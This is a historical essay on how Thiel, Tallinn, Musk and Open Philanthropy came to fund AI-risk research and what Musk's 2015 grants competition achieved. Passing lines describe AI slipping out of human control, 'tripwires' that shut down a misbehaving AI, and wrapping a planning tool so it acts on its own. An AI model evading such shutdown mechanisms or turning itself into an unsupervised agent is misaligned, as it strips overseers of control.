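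Thiel's position had changed much less than Yudkowsky's, although the lectures make the quarrel look like a change of heart. In 2007 he told Reason that only a totalitarian world state could make Joy's proposal work, and in 2025 he warned that limits on technology would lead to global totalitarian rule. This consistency makes it more believable that he always cared more about speed than control. If so, he helped pay to spread a concern that he only partly shared and later considered dangerous.

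### Tallinn and the essays

Tallinn is the clearest case of a donor whom the argument itself persuaded. He had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005 and was looking for something to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. He then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings and put them in order for his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met for four hours at a café in Millbrae, California, and Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

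Other accounts put the reading in 2009. Tallinn probably found the first essay in 2007 and did much of the reading later. He collected more than a thousand essays, many of them from a long series of posts that Yudkowsky did not finish until April 2009. A Popular Science article from the winter of 2018 describes a conference in Cambridge as nine years after the meeting, which would put the meeting in about 2009.

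Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, gives a different account, writing that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns" about superhuman AI. But DeepMind began in 2010, and Tallinn was already matching donations to the Singularity Institute that December. In a phone conversation in May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Kahn may still be partly right, since watching an AI company from the inside could well have made the danger feel closer. Tallinn also told Karnofsky that he expected breakthroughs to come from neuroscientists and start-ups trying to build general AI. DeepMind was such a start-up, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis had trained in neuroscience.

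Tallinn told Karnofsky that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster above ten per cent. He compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is the worst option. He thought the institute's most important contribution so far was pointing out the problem, since the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of it. Tallinn also wanted the institute to build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He knew of between two and five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted, and wanted many more.

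That wish explains how Tallinn later gave. By 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches, in the hope that one would succeed. In another conversation that year he said he usually gave promising people some seed money, then more if they stayed and became productive. He funded the Cambridge centre for respectability as well as research, and Popular Science puts his initial spending on it at close to $200,000. The centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons, which Tallinn called "gateway drugs" that might draw people in before they took up AI.

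Tallinn supplied some of that respectability himself. He said in 2018 that Huw Price, his co-founder at Cambridge, had heard the arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone with a reputation for practical software work did. Tallinn changed Price's mind without a gift, although his reputation and his wealth came from the same company.

Thiel's gifts to Yudkowsky's institute probably helped to recruit Tallinn, as did those of its other donors in those years. No patron can take credit for "Staring into the Singularity", the essay that caught Tallinn's attention. Yudkowsky wrote the first version in November 1996, more than three years before anyone set up an institute for him, and at a time when he welcomed superintelligence. But the arguments that alarmed Tallinn included recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, and he recalled getting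 that idea from posts Yudkowsky wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. The blog began in November 2006, when Yudkowsky was working for the institute and Thiel was one of its largest donors.

### Musk, Hassabis and Bostrom

Musk came to the subject through a conversation with Hassabis, who was trying to build general AI, over lunch at SpaceX's factory near Los Angeles in 2012. By the usual account, each described his own work as the most important project in the world. Musk argued that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI went wrong, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Musk then invested in DeepMind.

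Kahn writes that investing in DeepMind first made Musk worry about AI, as it did Tallinn. By Musk's own account, he was worried before he invested. He told CNBC in June 2014, a few months after Google bought the company, that he had put money into AI to keep an eye on it, not for the financial return, because he thought the outcome might be dangerous. Investors often find better reasons for an investment once it is over, but Musk's explanation fits his later behaviour, since he kept warning about AI after he had sold his shares and had nothing more to gain from DeepMind.

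Musk was already worried about AI when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, and he had warned about AI on television that June. In August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Kahn reports that Bostrom's views influenced him. They may have sharpened his argument and given him a source to cite. He gave to the Future of Life Institute five months after recommending the book.

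Court records from Musk's dispute with OpenAI add to this, though they concern his later gifts more than that one. Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2024, claiming that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had paid for. In his complaint, he traced his growing alarm to a 2012 conversation in which Hassabis described the dangers of AI. Musk had a strong legal interest in this account, because his case depended on his having given for safety and the public good.

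Emails that emerged in the case are better evidence, because their writers had no lawsuit in mind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In February 2016 Musk told OpenAI's other founders that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if the company won. He was plainly afraid, but much of his fear was that one company would control a powerful technology, which overlaps with AI risk but is not the same. Starting a rival laboratory is a sensible response to a monopoly, but it is doubtful as a response to the danger that nobody can control the AI.

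OpenAI published emails from 2017 and 2018 to show that Musk had wanted to control the organisation himself or attach it to Tesla. OpenAI was defending itself and chose which emails to release. Even if Musk wanted control, his fear of AI could still have been sincere, because someone who distrusts everyone else with a dangerous technology may well want to run it himself. The emails were also written after his January 2015 gift, so his public statements in 2014 remain the best guide to why he made it.

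### How far to trust the accounts

The simplest difficulty is that participants' memories of the dates are uncertain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who were there have corrected him once. A reader who commented on the post remembered the change as coming about a year earlier. Thiel said at Oxford that he got involved twenty years before the talk, which would be about 2003, more than two years before his first gift to the institute.

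The speakers also had something to gain. Yudkowsky wrote his posts to teach readers how clever people deceive themselves, and a story of slow, stubborn error suited that lesson. Thiel was campaigning against limits on technology when he described the institute as a promising group that had lost its nerve. In 2011 Tallinn was talking to a charity evaluator whose recommendation could have brought the institute a lot of money. He still told Karnofsky that it seemed to have enough funding for its current work. He had no reason to say this unless he believed it, so it deserves more weight than his praise.

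Donors can usually explain why they gave, but they are poor judges of what would have happened if they had not. Tallinn's remark is unusual because it also bears directly on that second question. It suggests that by 2011 one more gift of the same size would have done little for the institute's existing work. He wanted the institute to look for answers on a larger scale.

The accounts also come only from people who gave. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk came across the argument in an essay or a conversation and gave money, but other rich people at the same summits and dinners heard it and gave nothing, and hardly any of them have explained why. The donors' stories show that the argument could persuade a wealthy listener, but not how often it failed to.

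## How Open Philanthropy changed its mind, 2007 to 2017

Holden Karnofsky is one of the few people who heard the same argument about AI risk, rejected it and published his reasons. He did so years before he took up the cause, so readers can compare his later account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), with what he wrote at the time. He had no great fortune of his own, but from 2011 he helped Moskovitz and Tuna decide how to give theirs away. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky called his shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk.

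### Interest without conviction, 2007 to 2011

In 2007 Karnofsky met several people who would later belong to the effective altruism movement, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. They introduced him to Yudkowsky's views. He agreed that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nobody had reason to assume its goals would match human ones. But he felt unqualified to judge the Singularity Institute's work, and he thought the most important fact about it was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He also found the institute's staff unrealistic, because they seemed to think they might build general AI well ahead of everyone else.

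GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from June of that year, supports this recollection. In it, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money. He had recognised AI risk five years before Open Philanthropy made its first grant on the subject, but he still had no reason to think that money could help.

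Nick Beckstead, who later joined Karnofsky's staff, challenged him in the comments. Beckstead compared a donation to a vote, which will almost certainly not decide an election but can still be worth casting if the result affects millions of people. Karnofsky replied that he objected because he could not assign any probability to the institute's success, not because the probability was low. He thought that giving because of a huge imagined payoff would mean falling for "Pascal's Mugging", a term from the institute's own circle for handing over money because a stranger promises an enormous reward.

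Karnofsky examined the institute more closely in 2011, when GiveWell was planning to consider causes with less measurable results and its donors kept asking about AI. In his February interview with the institute's staff, he accepted that unfriendly AI could end humanity but doubted that this team could prevent it. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would respect, such as patents, publications or useful software. The staff referred him to Tallinn, who they said had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

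The discussion with Tallinn strengthened Karnofsky's objection. In emails after their phone call in May, they discussed an AI that would work like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would work out a plan, display it and do nothing more. Tallinn said he had not considered this possibility. A day later he answered that someone could make the system dangerous again by attaching a simple program that kept asking for the next step and carrying it out. Dario Amodei, a scientist who later advised Open Philanthropy, was also on the call. He suspected that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened. Tallinn had found the argument convincing enough to give money, but he could not persuade Karnofsky.

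### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky published his full case against the institute in May 2012. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections to its reasoning:

- An all-powerful AI with a supposedly friendly goal would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody could test it first.
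- The institute had ignored the difference between a "tool", which calculates the best action and shows it to a person, and an "agent", which carries it out. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and he thought tools were much safer.
- The institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. He thought there was a better than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

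Karnofsky also thought the institute was badly run. A thief had taken $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Thiel's support did not make the cause more credible to Karnofsky, who had found no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views and suspected that he disagreed with them. Thiel's interviews suggest this suspicion was right. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

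He also assumed that any important subject has qualified experts, and that the experts on this one were silent because they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that they had the difference between tools and agents in mind. This inference depended on the experts having considered the question, since they would have been just as silent if they had never thought about it.

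Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and conceded that its complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear written answer. His *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) defended the institute but described Karnofsky as someone who could change his mind about big things. Amodei, Beckstead and Tuna had also read the draft, so Tuna, one of the two people whose money Open Philanthropy would later spend on AI risk, knew the case against the institute from the start.

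### Why the experts were silent, 2013 to 2015

Karnofsky began to doubt his inference after GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013 and he met more people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly had no particular reason to dismiss AI risk, but took no interest in it or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. In January 2014 he discussed existential risk with the two leading figures at the institute, by then renamed MIRI (transcript in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He has cited a conversation with MIRI as one reason he stopped thinking that its staff relied on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

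GiveWell began a preliminary investigation of AI risk that month. Its staff spoke to the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. By June, Karnofsky's best guess was that researchers were inactive "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". He had changed his mind substantially before he could see how the public would receive Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

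The book's reception surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same argument as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it attracted praise, and Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and none of them used his argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. If that was true, those colleagues could not already have had a rebuttal that they were keeping to themselves.

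Technical progress also weakened his own rebuttal. Excitement was growing about deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Both made it hard to see how a system reached its decisions, and reinforcement learning seemed better suited to building agents than tools.

GiveWell's staff paused their investigation when they heard about the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico and sent representatives to it in January 2015. The representatives' reports convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

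The open letter that followed the conference was weaker evidence. Many prominent researchers signed it, but it covered AI research very broadly, and Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom. In a write-up of the cause that year, Open Philanthropy reasoned that if the signatories did support work on the risk of losing control of AI, this was a reason to take the danger seriously, and that if they did not, they had signed without examining the question, which was a reason to worry that qualified people were neglecting it. Because either reading favoured the same conclusion, the letter could not add much support for it. It did make an organised rejection by researchers less likely.

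### From conviction to priority

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the danger from AI was real, but he worried he had come to it too late. Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, how much useful work was possible and how neglected they were, and AI risk might no longer have been neglected after the praise for Bostrom's book and Musk's $10 million. Open Philanthropy nevertheless named AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks in March. It then added money to the Future of Life Institute's grants competition and hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, to survey the whole field.

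In 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that its senior staff would spend more time on AI risk that year than on any other cause. Karnofsky had come to think there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He still considered the cause neglected. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale, and publicity had grown much faster than the number of people doing the work.

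Before the announcement, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers, including likely critics, to talk, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers had spent little time on the question. The sample may be too favourable, because a few prominent people they expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. But the conversations support Karnofsky's new explanation for the experts' silence.

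Open Philanthropy therefore gave after AI risk had gained recognition, but it did so because it thought money could make the field grow faster, not simply because the subject had become respectable. Its own criteria would have ruled out giving if other donors had already met the need.

### Berkeley, MIRI and OpenAI

On 29 August, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy (2016) considered Russell, the centre's director, more focused on these risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority. Its staff hoped that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the subject and would establish the work as a normal part of AI research.

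Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, with no decision likely before 2017. The grant therefore probably determined when the centre opened. However, Russell was already concerned about AI risk before the grant, and Berkeley might eventually have had a centre without it.

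MIRI was a harder case. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review its work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research. They judged that the papers they reviewed amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years and settled on $500,000. Its stated reasons for giving anything were that its assessment might be wrong, that MIRI drew new people into the subject, and that its advisers agreed MIRI deserved some support for having explained the alignment problem so early. The last reason amounted to rewarding work that earlier donors had paid for. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest it had ever received.

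A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support to $1.25 million a year. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was one outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Karnofsky had decided in 2016 to read less into a lack of endorsements, but a strong endorsement could still lead his organisation to give much more.

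OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a $30 million grant for general support that came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory at the forefront would influence events far more than an organisation that only studied the risks. OpenAI's leaders already professed concern about those risks, so the grant was meant to influence how they acted on that concern.

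Ben Hoffman, a GiveWell analyst in 2015, objected that Open Philanthropy had bought a board seat. He argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that if OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence, it would draw attention and money away from groups that did study superintelligence, such as MIRI.

### What earlier patrons contributed

Patrons had little to do with some of what changed Karnofsky's mind, including the rise of deep learning and his friends' reports about their colleagues. Russell already held a chair at Berkeley. Of the earlier patrons, Martin has the strongest link to the change, through *Superintelligence*, because Karnofsky says plainly that the book's reception influenced him. Bostrom might have written the book in an ordinary university post, though probably more slowly. Tallinn contributed less directly, through the Future of Life Institute's conference.

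Open Philanthropy credits its early conversations with the people Thiel and Tallinn had supported at MIRI as part of the reason it investigated AI risk at all. But it also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. If that is right, the earlier gifts helped bring the argument to Karnofsky but also contributed to the silence among those researchers that kept him from accepting it.

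Earlier patrons also paid people who later worked for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser ran MIRI on its donors' money before he joined GiveWell. Beckstead and Dewey, the two main investigators of the 2016 grant to MIRI, had both worked at the Oxford institute. Shulman worked for the Singularity Institute before he became an Oxford research associate, and GiveWell consulted him in *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). These careers are better evidence for the relay than any single publication, because they connect earlier gifts to the people who advised on later ones.

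### An outside judge?

Many of these people were also friends. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Beckstead was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, who was then helping to run the competition. Five applicants to the competition had worked for or held associate posts at the Oxford institute, where Beckstead was still a research associate, and one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. By 2017 Karnofsky was living with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

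Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind, and he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the cause. GiveWell had noted that the people who thought broadly about global catastrophic risks mostly belonged to the effective altruism movement, "to which we have strong ties". This made it hard to find advisers who were both well informed and independent.

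The ties do not fully explain the change. Karnofsky had known some of these people since 2007, but he still published a harsh critique of their institute in 2012. In 2016 he and his colleagues gave MIRI one-sixth of the sum they had considered, despite the friendships. His closest ties to the field also developed while he was changing his mind, so they may be partly a result of the change. But the ties weaken any claim that Open Philanthropy's support independently confirmed the argument, because its staff and advisers came largely from the movement that had been making that argument for years.

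Relationships between Open Philanthropy and its grantees matter most for the OpenAI grant, which was the largest and involved the closest ties. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on the size of the grant, so outsiders cannot judge how much the relationships influenced the decision. The Berkeley page lists no ties, which is weak evidence that none existed. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the earlier ones, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees.

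## The 2015 grants competition: what Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute did

Before 2015, an AI researcher who worried about superintelligence had almost nowhere to apply for money to study it. Open Philanthropy described Musk's competition as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. The applications are therefore the best available evidence of how researchers outside the existing circle responded when money became available.

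### Puerto Rico, the letter and the pledge

About 80 people attended the conference that preceded the gift, held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from publishing each other's remarks without permission. According to CSER (2015), the Future of Life Institute organised the meeting with help from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, and Tallinn paid for it. Musk, who attended, was already one of the centre's advisers.

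The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the full scientific organising committee, which included Russell, Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, and Francesca Rossi, who was president of one of the field's main international conferences. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell were also members. They had led an earlier panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society, so part of the profession had already taken up the long-term question through its own institutions.

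Most of the programme covered jobs and the economy, the law on autonomous machines, and how and when researchers might build human-level AI. One three-hour session, on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, dealt directly with AI risk. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at it, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its review of the year that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the open letter by the end. The letter was a broad call for research to make AI robust and beneficial, so most people at a conference on the future of AI could sign it without changing their minds. Thousands more signed later, including research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was there, later called the conference a turning point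 in academic attention to AI risk, according to Timelines.

Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January and gave the letter as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them and was therefore giving the money.

This is the best-documented link between one patron's money and another's. Tallinn paid for the conference, the conference produced the letter, and Musk cited the letter. Musk had already voiced his concern in public the year before, but the letter may have determined when he gave and to whom, because it showed him that respectable scientists would take the money, and the conference had introduced him to people willing to distribute it.

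### How the competition worked

The institute opened the competition on 22 January, seeking research on making AI more robust or beneficial and excluding work meant to make it more capable. Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme, explained the distinction to Fortune by comparing it to two engineers at a nuclear power plant, one trying to make the reactor more efficient and the other making sure it does not blow up (Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*). The institute gave priority to research that would still help if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. Work on near-term problems also qualified if solving them looked like an important first step. Lawyers, economists and ethicists could apply alongside computer scientists.

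First proposals, of 300 to 1,000 words, were due on 1 March, a little over five weeks after the announcement. Applicants who got through had until 17 May to write full proposals. The institute planned to name the winners around 1 July and start paying them in September.

Only $6 million of Musk's $10 million was available in this round, and the institute had to spread it evenly over three years. This caused trouble because the institute was choosing all the projects at once. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's $2 million, so if every winner had asked for a single year, $4 million would have been left unallocated.

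Open Philanthropy's money came without that restriction. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei and concluded that the institute would have to reject a number of promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. It also suggested to some applicants that they spread their projects over more years, and many agreed. In late June its representatives attended the review panel's meeting, where they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

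Without Open Philanthropy's money, the competition was very unlikely to have funded those extra projects, because Musk's contribution was capped from the start. Open Philanthropy's effect on the list of winners is therefore unusually clear. Its effect on research is less clear, because Open Philanthropy thought it relatively likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would. This judgment is more believable because a funder has little to gain from admitting it, but Open Philanthropy did not say how many projects it had in mind.

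Between the two rounds, the institute emailed finalists urging them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". It predicted a much higher success rate for requests of $250,000 than for $500,000, and another significant rise at $100,000. It explained that it had received so many good proposals that reviewers would be tempted to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It also suggested that winning a small grant could lead to follow-up grants later.

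The institute limited overhead, the share that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 15 per cent, which made its grants go further. At a university that normally adds 50 per cent to the direct cost of research, a funder would have to pay about $326,000 to buy what $250,000 bought under this limit. But some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate the lower rate with their employers, and Open Philanthropy spoke to several who were thinking of withdrawing because a long application for a small sum hardly seemed worth the trouble. Those applicants stayed in, but others withdrew, including some with strong proposals from leading institutions.

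### The winners

On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) called their field a "new branch" of AI research. The winners shared about $7 million. The largest known award was $1.5 million, a fifth of the total, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*). The other 36 projects averaged about $158,000.

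Some of the winners worked directly on AI risk. Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how an AI system might learn what people value. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human ones. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a small forecasting project that Open Philanthropy later supported, also won a grant.

Many others took on problems that ordinary AI systems already had. Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI, wanted learning systems to detect situations their designers had not anticipated. Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on systems that estimate their own uncertainty correctly, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon on systems that explain their decisions to people. Michael Webb, also at Stanford, studied the economic effects of AI. Heather Roff received $136,000 to examine human control of autonomous weapons, and another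 team studied who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm.

Any of these could matter for AI risk one day, since a machine that recognises when a task is beyond it is safer however capable it is. But a newspaper reader in July 2015 would have learned mostly about things other than AI risk. Tegmark told the press that the Terminator films distracted from "the real issues posed by future AI", and Fortune illustrated the research with a robot car that runs a red light. The competition therefore did more for AI safety in the broad sense than for recognition of AI risk, since only part of the money went to work on that risk.

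Deep learning was the most active part of AI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy found it somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that pressure on budgets was one cause and may have driven away some of the leading laboratories, but it never got to ask those who withdrew. Another possible explanation is that the institute gave grants only to researchers at universities and other nonprofits, while Google, Facebook and Baidu employed many of the leading deep-learning researchers. The subject does not seem to have put these companies' researchers off, since Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, had all gone to Puerto Rico.

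Several winners were close to the people awarding the grants. Russell and Rossi, both winners, sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. Dewey was a research fellow at the Oxford institute, which shared the $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety circle, though its staff had friends among both the applicants and the people awarding the grants. The field was so small that it would have been hard to assemble a panel with no connections to the applicants. Still, these ties make the list of winners weak evidence of how far interest in AI risk had spread.

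### Three hundred short proposals

The number of applicants is better evidence of that. Besides the five applicants with ties to the Oxford institute, Open Philanthropy listed two proposals from MIRI and two from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity central to that movement. Even if there were several times as many insiders, most of the nearly 300 applicants must have come from outside the circle.

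The applicants may already have cared about the subject and needed only a funder, they may have turned to it because there was money, or they may have described work they would have done anyway in the words the funder was looking for. The institute had run no earlier competition for comparison, so the answer has to come from the terms of this one.

A researcher could write the 300 words for the first application in an afternoon, and attach a CV and a draft budget, without deciding to change anything. The institute's members also advertised the competition. In January, Tegmark, Rossi, Russell and their colleague Richard Mallah went to the AAAI's conference to urge researchers to think about safety, and Tegmark presented the grants programme at a workshop on funding. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the proposals itself, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than it had expected from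 the institute's poll of reviewers.

The subject was also defined loosely enough that researchers could relabel their existing work honestly. Someone who had spent years making machine-learning systems easier to interpret could truthfully say that the work would make AI more robust. Some applicants complained that they could not tell which research qualified.

But some winners clearly had an interest that predated the money. The institute and Open Philanthropy name eleven individual winners in their accounts, and seven of them (Russell, Dietterich, Rossi, Roff, Grace, Christiano and Evans) had been in Puerto Rico before Musk announced his gift. That proportion is probably higher than among the winners as a whole, since press releases tend to mention the well connected. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding, which could mean that she already had the interest but lacked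 a funder, or could simply reflect gratitude for the grant.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to measure how much money it takes to move scientists to a new subject. Most NIH competitions are open, so scientists can propose any project within the agency's broad mission. But the NIH also issues requests for applications on stated subjects and sets money aside for them, much as the Future of Life Institute did.

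Myers scored how similar each request was to each scientist's published work, using the method that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Two texts score highly if they share many topics, and rare topics count for more. Matching about 140,000 potential applicants with the requests open to them gave 20.2 million scientist-request pairs. The scientist applied in roughly one of every 1,800 pairs.

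Myers used these choices to estimate how the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and, separately, with the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the amount of similarity a scientist will give up for a little more money. This is (∂V/∂p) ÷ (∂V/∂s), where V is what the scientist expects to gain by applying, p is the money and s is the similarity. The calculation also has to allow for competitors, because a request that attracts one scientist for some reason missing from the data will attract others for the same reason. Myers therefore predicted each competitor's decision from the similarity between the request and that competitor's own work.

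Scientists were very reluctant to change direction. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of shifting a scientist by one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, compares this small shift to switching from testing a vaccine against one virus in a particular animal to testing a vaccine against another virus in the same animal. Being among the one per cent of scientists closest to a request had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

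If an extra $1 million was a fourfold increase, Myers's scientists were already getting about $333,000 a year. The average project in Musk's competition, excluding the joint centre, received $158,000 in total. Even if every project had lasted only one year, the average grant would have been about half what Myers's scientists were already getting, and far less than the extra $1 million they wanted for a modest change of subject.

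The comparison is rough, because a biologist who changes subject may need new equipment costing more than $100,000, while a computer scientist often needs little beyond time and a student. Money also may not have been the main attraction. If, as Karnofsky had heard, some researchers avoided AI risk for fear of looking unserious, then a famous donor and a letter signed by leaders of their field removed that obstacle. A small grant could then have drawn people who would have turned down a larger one in 2010. But this would have attracted people who were already curious and done little to change the minds of those who were not.

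Relabelling is harder to detect, because a funder mostly sees descriptions of the work. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, tested for something close to it. They sorted the descriptions of 26,510 European and American health projects, and the resulting publications, into five types of research, from laboratory biology to health policy. As the European Union steered its collaborative programmes towards patients and health systems, the descriptions of the projects it funded moved sharply in that direction. The publications moved much less, and basic biology remained central to them.

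Relabelling would produce that pattern, but so could honest projects that ran into basic questions along the way. The pattern also suggests that Myers's price estimate may be too low. Myers compared applicants' proposals with their earlier publications, and if some applicants changed their wording more than their work, they moved less for the money than the figures imply.

The least likely explanation for most of the 300 is therefore that the money changed their views. The competition seems mainly to have found people whose existing work was close to the subject, or could be presented as close, and given them a reason to say so. This still had an effect, because a researcher who has described a project as AI safety in a grant application has students and colleagues who will hear the term, and may begin to read what others write under it.

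### What happened to the grantees

Most of those who stayed with AI risk had taken it up before the competition. Russell had warned about superintelligence in print in 2014, and in 2016 he became director of the Berkeley centre, whose opening was funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, not by the competition. Christiano was working at OpenAI by 2017. Evans went on to study whether language models give truthful answers.

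The money most clearly made a difference in Grace's case. AI Impacts received $49,310, which, with a smaller grant from the Oxford institute, was enough to employ one part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that the project was no longer in urgent need of support, which implies that it had been. The project, which also existed before the competition, survived on a sum that would be small for a university department. In 2017 she and Evans co-authored a large survey of machine-learning researchers about when AI would outperform people.

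Among the more conventional grantees, Dietterich made robust AI the theme of his presidential address to the AAAI in 2016. He had discussed AI risk with GiveWell's staff in 2014, so he too had some interest before the grant. Veloso left for JPMorgan in 2018 to lead its AI research. These are among the best-known winners, and less prominent ones may have left the subject more often. Dinerstein notes that many scientists in the NIH data went back to their old interests when the targeted grant ended.

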